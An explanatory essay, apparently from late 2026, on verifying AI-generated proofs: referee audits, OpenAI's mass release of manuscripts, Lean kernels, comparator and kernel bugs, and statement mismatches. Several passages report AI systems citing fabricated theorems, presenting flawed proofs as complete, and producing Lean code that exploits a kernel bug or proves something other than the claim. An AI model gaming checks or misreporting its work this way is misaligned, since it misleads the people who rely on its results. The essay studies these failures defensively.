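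*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined the evidence for the ten results. It confirms that, according to the data supplied with the code, none of the ten main formal proofs contains a placeholder for a missing step. It notes that an auditor may examine the basis for a proof without reconstructing every line. It also warns that a collection of favourable reports can make a question look more settled than it is. Ten reports from people who have only inspected the files are much weaker evidence than one from a specialist who has worked through the argument, but the headline "experts reviewed the proofs" could describe either.

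The audit cites OpenAI's mistake on problem 2 as a reason to keep asking specialists. Lean could have prevented that kind of mistake if the formal statement was correct, but it can't check whether a manuscript credits the people whose ideas it uses, so someone who knows the literature still has to judge that.

### 722 manuscripts without referees

In October, a month after announcing a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 open problems. No editor appointed referees for them. The company described the manuscripts as raw research data. More than half of the results lacked a complete formal proof, and the company acknowledged that these might contain errors.

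In First Proof, thirty referees spent two days checking 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of one person's time per solution. At that rate, checking 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,100 working days. The true figure is probably much higher, since First Proof's solutions could be no longer than twelve pages and its referees had known answers to compare them with.

People read the manuscripts that interested them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 connected with number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of those had a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

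Some experts gave up early. Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better. Discarding an unreadable proof does not show that it is wrong, so its correctness remains unknown until someone else checks it.

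OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts affected by a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts with finding the sign error. OpenAI's account would mean that it published the manuscripts before it had finished checking them, while Infobae's would mean that outside experts caught at least one serious mistake very quickly by reading them.

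Referees usually trust cited theorems, which is reasonable when other mathematicians have studied those theorems for years. It is much riskier when the cited result is in another unread manuscript released the same day, as it was for two of the three. Alex Townsend of Cornell University wasn't surprised that the error had spread, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

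The error rate could be higher than the 0.4% implied by three withdrawals out of 722, because nobody knows how many of the others an expert has read closely. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If the company also released the failed attempts, outsiders could find out how often the model presents a flawed proof as complete, which would partly make up for the lack of an author's reputation.

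The number of experts willing to check these proofs may also shrink. The Association for Human Mathematics described the release as a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The company has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results.

### Which errors needed a specialist

None of these cases compared specialists with generalists on the same proofs, but the second-batch reports describe the errors precisely enough to show what a reader would have needed to know to find them.

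| Subject | Error | What a reader needed |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry of rectangles | A made-up theorem, equivalent to the one the system had to prove, with a real paper cited as its source | A copy of the cited paper |
| Geometry of rectangles | Two false inequalities on the first page | A simple scaling argument |
| Random heat flow | A theorem that holds for almost all starting points, used as if it held for all of them | Close knowledge of that theorem |
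| Matroids | A "known fact" that appears nowhere in the literature | Wide knowledge of the literature |
| Operator algebras | A wrong definition of the central concept | Knowledge of the right definition |

A good mathematician from another field could have found the first two. To check the false inequalities, a referee imagined enlarging both four-dimensional rectangles by the same factor. Doubling them multiplies one side of each inequality by 16 and the other by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

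The error in the proof about random heat flow was much harder to spot. The solution was presented as complete and correctly identified the crucial point, but dealt with it by citing a theorem that wasn't strong enough. All three specialists rejected the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the error would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". A generalist who opened the cited source would have found a real theorem that closely resembled the one the proof needed.

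The specialists who checked the matroid proof found that neither of the citations given for one claim supported it. They thought the claim was probably true, but they spent a lot of time looking for a proof and concluded that it would take substantial work. A generalist could also have noticed the problem with the citations, but might have assumed that a better one existed.

Specialists were also better placed to notice missing credit. Three systems proved a theorem about folded strips by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who had contributed the problem. Their mathematics was correct, so someone checking only the logic would have found nothing wrong. But two of the solutions reused the paper's labels, B, T, D and H, without citing it. One referee, who the editors say is identifiable from the review, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited older papers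 on the subject but not "mine".

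## What a proof assistant checks, and who vouches for it

If an AI system writes its proof in Lean as well as in prose, referees don't have to look for false steps, because Lean's kernel checks every step. People still have to confirm that the kernel checked the proof and that the proof is of the right theorem. On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code on his blog, Xena: whether the formal statement matches the claim in prose, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that formal statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The first question takes mathematical judgement, but people can answer the other three mostly by running programs.

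### From source code to acceptance

Lean processes a proof in two stages. A large program, the *elaborator*, expands the author's shorthand into a complete argument in Lean's basic logic, and the much smaller kernel then checks that argument. In the proof that a + b is even, the shorthand was `ha.add hb`. The elaborator finds the Mathlib theorem this refers to, which says that m + n is even whenever m and n are, and works out that m is a and n is b. The kernel confirms that applying the theorem to a and b gives `Even (a + b)`. If the author had used `ha` twice, the result would have been `Even (a + a)`, and Lean would have rejected the proof. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

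Compiling a project puts every file through both stages. For a short proof this takes seconds. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a *sandbox*, which keeps a program from damaging the rest of the computer, and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. Few mathematicians own such a machine, so checking the largest proofs may depend on help from a company or a university.

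When Lean accepts a theorem, the editor shows blue double check marks beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, these marks are enough in everyday use, when the only danger is an honest mistake by the author. Lean's developers recommend further checks for code that may have been written to mislead people, and they include unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

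One such check is to list the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving them. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing the word `sorry`. If the gap is in an earlier result the theorem uses, the check marks still appear beside the theorem. An author could also declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` reveals both the gap and the added axiom. A normal proof relies on at most three axioms, all standard in Lean. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

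In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed how far the check marks can mislead. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* includes a screenshot of a nonsensical proof of the theorem with check marks beside it. The company's researchers had been using GPT-5.6 to review code, and found a mistake in a function that Lean uses to cut up strings of text. The mistake was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have corrected it.

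The most thorough of the recommended checks uses a program called comparator. Someone who wants to check a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis first writes a short file containing only the formal statement, with `sorry` in place of a proof. As Reservoir's *Comparator* explains, the program then does the following:

1. It compiles the statement file and the submitted proof in a sandbox.
2. It exports each of them to a file that records the definitions and proofs but can't run as a program.
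3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the submitted proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through the kernel again and, if the user wishes, through an independent kernel called nanoda.

Comparing the definitions is necessary because a dishonest author could keep a theorem's wording but change what a word in it means, for instance by defining "even" so that every number is even. The export is necessary because Lean code can run other commands while it compiles, and might tamper with the program meant to check it.

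Comparator can't prevent every kind of cheating. Suppose a competition asks contestants to settle the Riemann Hypothesis by filling in a blank with "true" or "false" and then proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to what they wrote. A contestant could write the hypothesis itself in the blank, and comparator would accept the proof because the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Its developers insist on another check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition for the contestant to fill in.

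### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a complete disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but nobody has proved it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour, according to the part of their account that the user skybrian reposted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

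The bug involved definitions that refer to themselves through other definitions. To handle one, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary definition. Some parts of the original could be lost in this step, and the kernel never checked them. Kumar's code hid a meaningless expression in one of these parts. Comparator used the same kernel, so it would not have caught the expression on its own, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges.

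Running a second kernel, nanoda, should have exposed the trick, because nanoda did check the hidden expression. But it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed only a week earlier, and the old version wrongly accepted the expression. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't exclude the possibility that the AI model had seen the bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, didn't help either, because its author had adapted that part of it from the official kernel. Its verdict on this point was therefore not independent, as in Goldman's example of a disciple who believes whatever the guru believes.

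Two kernels, like two independent human checkers, protect well against honest mistakes, because an accidental error is very unlikely to hit a weakness in both programs. They protect less well against someone who looks for a bug in each program and writes one proof that exploits both. This is much harder than fooling a single kernel, and impossible if users keep both programs up to date and no undiscovered bugs remain, but nobody can be sure that none remain.

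Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found another, less serious bug, which was fixed on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), a program could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel. Comparator guards against such an exploit by checking an exported copy of the proof.

### A checker that comes with its own proof

These bugs led Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, to look for something stronger than a collection of kernels, as he describes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). He thought two things had changed in 2026: AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent asked to prove a hard theorem might look for a loophole instead. He says he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to.

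His first idea was a checker that would use set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took. He asked Claude to build one at the end of July, and after a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib. But the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use, so he abandoned it.

Breitner's later program, con-leche, is a *verified* checker, meaning that it comes with a proof about the program itself. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), this proof establishes, relative to set theory, that con-leche cannot accept a false proof. Its users therefore don't have to take on trust, as users of an ordinary kernel do, that the programmers made no serious mistakes and that Lean's logic contains no hidden contradiction. They still have to trust the computer that runs the program and set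 theory, in which mathematicians have worked for about a century without finding a contradiction. They also have to trust whoever checked the proof about con-leche, though people need to examine that proof only once, however many other proofs con-leche checks. People still have to do the statement check themselves.

Developers also test checkers with planted errors. On 28 November, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, covered 36 checkers in languages from C++ to COBOL. Its test suite contained 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all the invalid proofs. Con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it declined to judge three of them and six of the valid ones. The least reliable checker accepted six invalid proofs. Human reviewers have no comparable public scores. The tests can include only the kinds of error that somebody has already thought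 of, so a perfect score is weaker evidence than a proof that the checker is correct.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. He believed that, working with Claude, he had discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that, under the hypothesis, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If this is true, the number of primes below any given value stays as close as possible to the standard estimate. Computers had confirmed that trillions of the points lie on the line, but there are infinitely many to check.

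Alpöge had worked on the problem in earnest since 6 October and had the main breakthrough on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. He set the direction of the research, but said that by the end Claude was far ahead of him and that the proof used methods outside his specialism that he didn't fully understand. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him admitting that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He might therefore have been unable to answer a referee's question about a difficult step.

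Alpöge's work with Claude had also produced more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released. Someone reading 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to read them all, without checking anything. He instead published the proof as Lean code, in 175,187 files totaling 17,374,215 lines.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, using Buzzard's four questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, and Alpöge had not written it. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof existed. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement. Several checkers, including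 the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled every file and kept a public record of his checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the five main theorems, which include a version of the hypothesis for a larger family of functions, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly. Nanoda accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes, using 80 parallel threads. Lean4lean also accepted every file, after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps for five of them.

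The communities' certificate went slightly beyond this record by listing Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November Sutherland's own run of that kernel on the full export had not finished. Somebody else may have completed a run before him, and the kernel had already accepted each file separately. The difference hardly affects the case for the proof, but it shows the value of a dated log in which outsiders can see what has actually run.

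| Who | What they vouched for | What they had to know about |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's reviewers | The formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis | Number theory and Lean |
| Dozens of volunteers | The code compiles and gives the same exported proof | Running large Lean projects |
| Authors of the checkers | Their programs reject invalid proofs | Logic and programming |
| Andrew Sutherland | Particular programs accepted the proof | Running and recording the checks |
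| Lean and Mathlib communities | Both the statement and the proof are correct | Weighing all of this evidence |

Nobody in the table had to follow Alpöge's argument. Only the Mathlib reviewers needed to know number theory, and they finished their work before the proof existed, when nobody could have known which mistake in the statement would help him. Even a distinguished specialist in the zeta function would have been a poor choice for most of these jobs without experience using Lean.

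Some of the people involved had interests in the outcome. Lean's developers want mathematicians to trust Lean. Anthropic first sold shares to the public the day before Alpöge's announcement, and he called the timing "horrible". These interests would be a strong reason for caution if outsiders had to take these people's word, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks, and anyone who found a real failure would have good reason to publish it.

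All of the checkers read the same exported file, but this also matters little, because the file is the proof they are testing, not a shared source of error like a mistaken lemma. If it contains a valid proof of the right statement, the hypothesis is true, regardless of which program produced the file or whether that program had bugs.

Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being amiss was approximately zero. That seems a fair summary of the evidence about validity, and it is much stronger than the "99% certain" of the twelve referees on the Kepler conjecture. News reports have occasionally overstated the evidence. ENTER.CO, for example, wrongly credits nanoda with con-leche's formal guarantee.

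### A readable proof with a missing file

Alpöge also published a more conventional paper on 20 November, written with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, a specialist in fluid equations. In 79 pages, they claim that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid's speed to become infinite in a finite time without any outside force. OpenAI's September result on the same equations relied on an outside force, which the official statement of the prize problem permits.

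Specialists could read a paper of that length in full. But one key step depends on a file of numerical data that Buckmaster and Alpöge did not release with it, whereas the referees of the Kepler conjecture had the calculations. Buckmaster and Alpöge said the file would follow, and until it does, as Hindustan Times points out, nobody can check the result completely. A specialist who worked through all 79 pages and found no mistake could vouch only that the result holds if the missing numbers have the properties the argument needs.

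The two releases shared an author and came out on the same day, so his reputation can't explain why outsiders had much more reason to believe one of them. No one could read the Riemann proof, but everything needed to check it was public. OpenAI's September proof was similar in this respect. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, says in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that it came with hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean code, and that people outside the company had run the code through checkers they had built.

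### Does an unread proof count as checked?

Until recently, few mathematicians had to judge a proof that a computer had checked but no person had read, because formal proofs took so long to write. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising one page of a textbook took days or even weeks. Buzzard had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. According to de Moura, Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when people asked whether AI would help, and an AI system then did the work in 11 days.

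In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and checked them by computer. In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could look over all of it and follow it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this proof. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must allow a kind of experiment into mathematics, since people believe the computer's result because such machines have proved reliable. He compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

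Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. If he was right, an argument of 17 million lines can still be a proof, and people need only ask whether they have another reliable way to check it. Lean's kernel is a better way than Appel and Haken had, because it has checked all of Mathlib, while their programs were written for one theorem and had no wider record of success. In 2005, Georges Gonthier used another proof assistant, Coq, to check the whole four-colour proof, including the calculations. Lean's users also don't have to take one checker's word, as the Martians did with Simon, because a sceptic can write a new checker for Lean, and dozens of people have.

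Still, Tymoczko was right that the evidence has changed. In the Riemann case, Hardwig's chain of people who rely on one another ends with some who have seen programs accept a proof and others who understand why the programs are reliable, but none who can explain why the hypothesis is true.

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a different objection in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others simplify it, generalise it and use it in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a computer's verification of a program could never go through this process because nobody would want to read it. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines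 of code, comes back several hours later, and finds a 20,000-line verification and the word "VERIFIED". They did not think this should give the programmer much confidence.

They were writing about software, where a full description of what a program should do may be long and change every few months. The Riemann Hypothesis takes one line of Lean, using definitions already in Mathlib, and number theorists understood it long before anyone wrote that line. A social process did take place in November, although people examined the tools and not the argument. They compiled the code on their own machines, contributed their own checkers and compared the results in public. This is better than reading for finding false steps. A kernel would have immediately rejected the false lemma that Voevodsky's readers missed.

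Simplifying a proof and using its methods elsewhere can expose errors, but they also help people understand the mathematics. William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about whether the theorem was true. By Thurston's standard, somebody could regard the Riemann proof as thoroughly checked and still be disappointed with it.

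The mathematician Terence Tao has used the phrase "proof digestion" for the work of understanding and explaining a proof, as distinct from generating and verifying it. AI systems have made generation much faster, and proof assistants have made verification much faster, so undigested proofs can now accumulate. Digesting the Riemann proof might mean finding the few ideas on which its 17 million lines depend, discarding what is unnecessary, and learning whether the same ideas solve other problems. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft explanation of the methods by 22 November. Alpöge also wants to understand his proof better and simplify it, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*.

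Mathematicians who have commented on the 2026 proofs disagree less about their validity than the philosophical dispute might suggest. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understands it yet. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who leads a project to formalise the prime number theorem in Lean, called the computer "way pickier than I am". De Moura says many mathematicians had never heard of Lean and reasonably ask whether it has bugs, but he thinks most of the remaining distrust of OpenAI's work is ethical. He says Peter Scholze has vowed to die without ever using AI. Scholze has himself asked Lean users to check one of his theorems, so he probably doesn't object to machine checking itself.

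The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, unwire.hk reports. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians worldwide must generally accept it. The institute had responded more quickly to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September, saying within three days that the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Mathematicians generally accepted Perelman's proof only after three pairs of them had written it out in detail. No previous prize problem has tested whether mathematicians will accept a proof on the strength of a certificate before anyone has written it out in this way.

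## Checking that the formal statement says what is claimed

Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof fits a formal statement, but the claim people care about is usually a sentence in a paper or a press release. Comparator can't confirm that the two match, because someone must first give it a file containing the right statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger that a formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant *specification risk*, and treat it as the human's responsibility. An AI system can read both the prose and the code, but it can only give an opinion on whether they match, and someone has to decide how far to trust it.

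### A wrong statement of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's post on Xena includes an attempt to write it in Lean that is equivalent to this one:

```
∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Even so, the statement looks right and Lean compiles it. To correct it, the author has to add the conditions that a, b and c are greater than 0.

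This particular mistake would soon come to light, because nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse if a slip makes the statement true and easy. Suppose that someone remembers to exclude 0 but moves cⁿ to the other side:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n - c^n + b^n ≠ 0
```

Fermat's Last Theorem can be written as aⁿ − cⁿ + bⁿ ≠ 0, for positive natural numbers a, b and c and any n greater than 2. On paper this is equivalent to the usual statement. In Lean, however, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 8 − 27 is 0. Since aⁿ − cⁿ can't be negative and bⁿ is at least 1, the total can never be 0. A beginner could prove this version in a few lines, and Lean's kernel would rightly accept the proof. Comparator would accept it too if the statement file contained the same formula. A number theorist who didn't know Lean's convention would probably see nothing wrong.

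### How the task grows

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it needs only whole numbers and powers. The Riemann Hypothesis was also an easy case, because Mathlib's reviewers had vetted the statement before anyone had a proof. But many theorems are about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define. One example is the Hodge conjecture, which concerns smooth shapes given by polynomial equations. Roughly, it predicts that certain algebraic features of such a shape all come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Stating this in Lean requires the *cycle class map*, which assigns a feature to each smaller shape, and Mathlib lacks it. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement that in November 2026 relied on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Someone would have to understand the definitions in that code to tell whether a proof of the statement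 proved the Hodge conjecture.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Most of these groups belong to infinite families, but 26 "sporadic" groups do not and must be defined individually. The AI company Axiom announced that its system had proved the classification in Lean. According to Xena, the file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated code. Someone checking the statement needs to read only the 5,600 or so lines containing the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. At a minute per line, that would take more than two working weeks, while reading all the imported lines would take about two years. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

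He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This makes sense because if a slip in the code had turned one sporadic group into something else, the real group would usually be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, so nobody could prove it. A list that is too broad would be harder to detect. If one entry were so loosely worded that it admitted every simple group, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still compile.

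Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents also turned the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The definitions in such a work build on one another, so a mistake in an early one affects everything that depends on it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that a single false translation in Mathlib could make later results invalid. Strictly, those results would still be true as written in the code, but they might not be about the objects their names suggest.

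### When the code proves a different theorem

A paper's Lean code can compile and still prove something other than the theorem in the paper's title. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, and says on Xena that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of the code covers only intermediate results, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations.

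One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The conjecture concerns the multiplicity of a ring, a number that measures how badly behaved a geometric object is at a point. The main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4 rather than the full conjecture. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would wrongly think that a computer had confirmed the conjecture.

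Earlier in the same post, Buzzard says that around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, not 290. He doesn't explain the difference, but the 325 counts papers and the 290 counts theorems. Several papers may share a theorem, which could account for the gap, since therandomarchivist, in *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*, describes the release as 372 families of results spread across the manuscripts. The same post says that about 42% of the "principal results" have formal proofs. The problem is about equally common whether measured against theorems or papers, since 38 is 13% of 290 and 12% of 325.

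The announced claim may also come from a press release. An outside committee put OpenAI's Yang–Mills result through stronger tests than a simple compilation, but *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code establishes only a weak kind of "existence" that the official prize problem explicitly excludes. Someone has to read the prize problem to settle an argument like this, because running the code again can't settle it.

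### When the code contains a different proof

Even if the formal theorem is exactly the announced one, the Lean proof may not follow the written proof. OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) as both a 166-page write-up and a Lean formalisation. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quotes Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, who didn't think anyone had completely verified the write-up "on the human side". Readers might reasonably have hoped that Lean had verified it for them, which it could do only if the Lean proof followed the same argument.

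Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found that they differ. In one of their two examples, the number of derivatives in an estimate is not the same. The other comes from Lemma 10.5, part of which shows that two solutions of a certain problem must have the same velocity. The proof considers the difference between the two velocities, w, and aims to show that it is zero. Along the way it needs an upper bound on a quantity that combines w with the difference in pressure inside a ball of radius R. Let B measure the size of w in the ball and A how sharply w varies there, and let C be a constant. The two bounds are:

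```
Paper:  (C/R) × [ (B + 1)·B^(1/2) + R^(-3/4)·B^(3/4) ]
Lean:   C × [ (B^(1/2) + 1)·(A/R + 1/R^2) + R^(-7/4)·B^(3/4) ]
```

The last terms match once one multiplies out the paper's bracket, but the first terms do not, and A appears only in the Lean version. This is because the two proofs use different results about an operation called the Riesz transform. The paper relies on a published theorem. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact, but this brings in the derivative of w, which A measures.

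Either bound might be enough to prove the lemma. But Lean has checked only the second, so a mathematician who wants to use the paper's inequality elsewhere can't cite the code to support it. Lean also hasn't checked whether the paper applies the published theorem correctly.

Bastounis and colleagues think such differences are likely whenever compiling is the only test of success. An AI system starts from a written proof and a formal statement, and keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If it can't formalise a step, it may repair the step or find another route, and the kernel will accept any valid proof. The system therefore most needs to depart from the written proof where that proof is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found their two examples by laborious manual comparison and expect there are more. Based on a preliminary look, they also think OpenAI's companion result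 on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, very likely has substantial mismatches, but this is still a prediction.

They don't claim that the written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Hansen, who works at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. This is a good answer to doubts about the theorem, which needs only one proof. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, also say there now seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct. But if the two proofs are distinct, the Lean code can't certify the 166-page written proof, which people will read to find out why the theorem is true.

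Avigad and colleagues, who include several experienced Lean users, say that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's October release "diverge in subtle or significant ways", though they don't give a number. Bastounis and colleagues point out that if an AI system translated the Lean proof back into prose for publication to avoid this mismatch, someone would still have to check the new prose against the Lean proof.

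### What a theorem about translation implies

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem about how hard faithful translation can be. They imagine a textbook whose author chooses a polynomial p from a long list and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

```
p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0
```

has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

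The algebra is trivial, but N may not exist. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies. Lean still accepts a natural-looking translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N is then 0, r is 1, and the algebra works. As with the subtraction that stops at 0, Lean returns a value where a mathematician would say there is none.

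Translating the remark faithfully requires knowing whether N exists. For any computer program, mathematicians can construct a polynomial with nine unknowns whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs for ever. The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will stop on a given input, and no program can solve it in every case. Even a hypothetical device that solved it would not be enough here. One could use the device to check input 0, then 1, then 2, and would eventually find an input on which the program never stops, if there were one. If there weren't, the search would go on for ever, and Bastounis and colleagues show that no other way of using the device avoids this in every case. They then construct families of definitions that are even harder, with no limit on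 the difficulty, and conclude informally that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem".

This slogan is easy to misread. They rule out only a program that, for every member of an infinite family built to be difficult, either gives a faithful translation or correctly reports that none is possible. This doesn't make any particular theorem hard to translate, and a person who knows Lean can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. It doesn't favour people over machines either, because nobody has a general method for deciding whether N exists. A translator might also say that it doesn't know, or translate the remark with a condition attached, "if N exists, then…". The condition isn't quite what the textbook's author wrote, but it would alert a reader to the missing step.

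The theorem means that no AI company can offer a translator that handles everything and never makes mistakes. But Buzzard's 38 theorems and the two Navier–Stokes bounds are better evidence of how often translation fails in practice, and none of them depended on an undecidable question.

### Who can do a statement check

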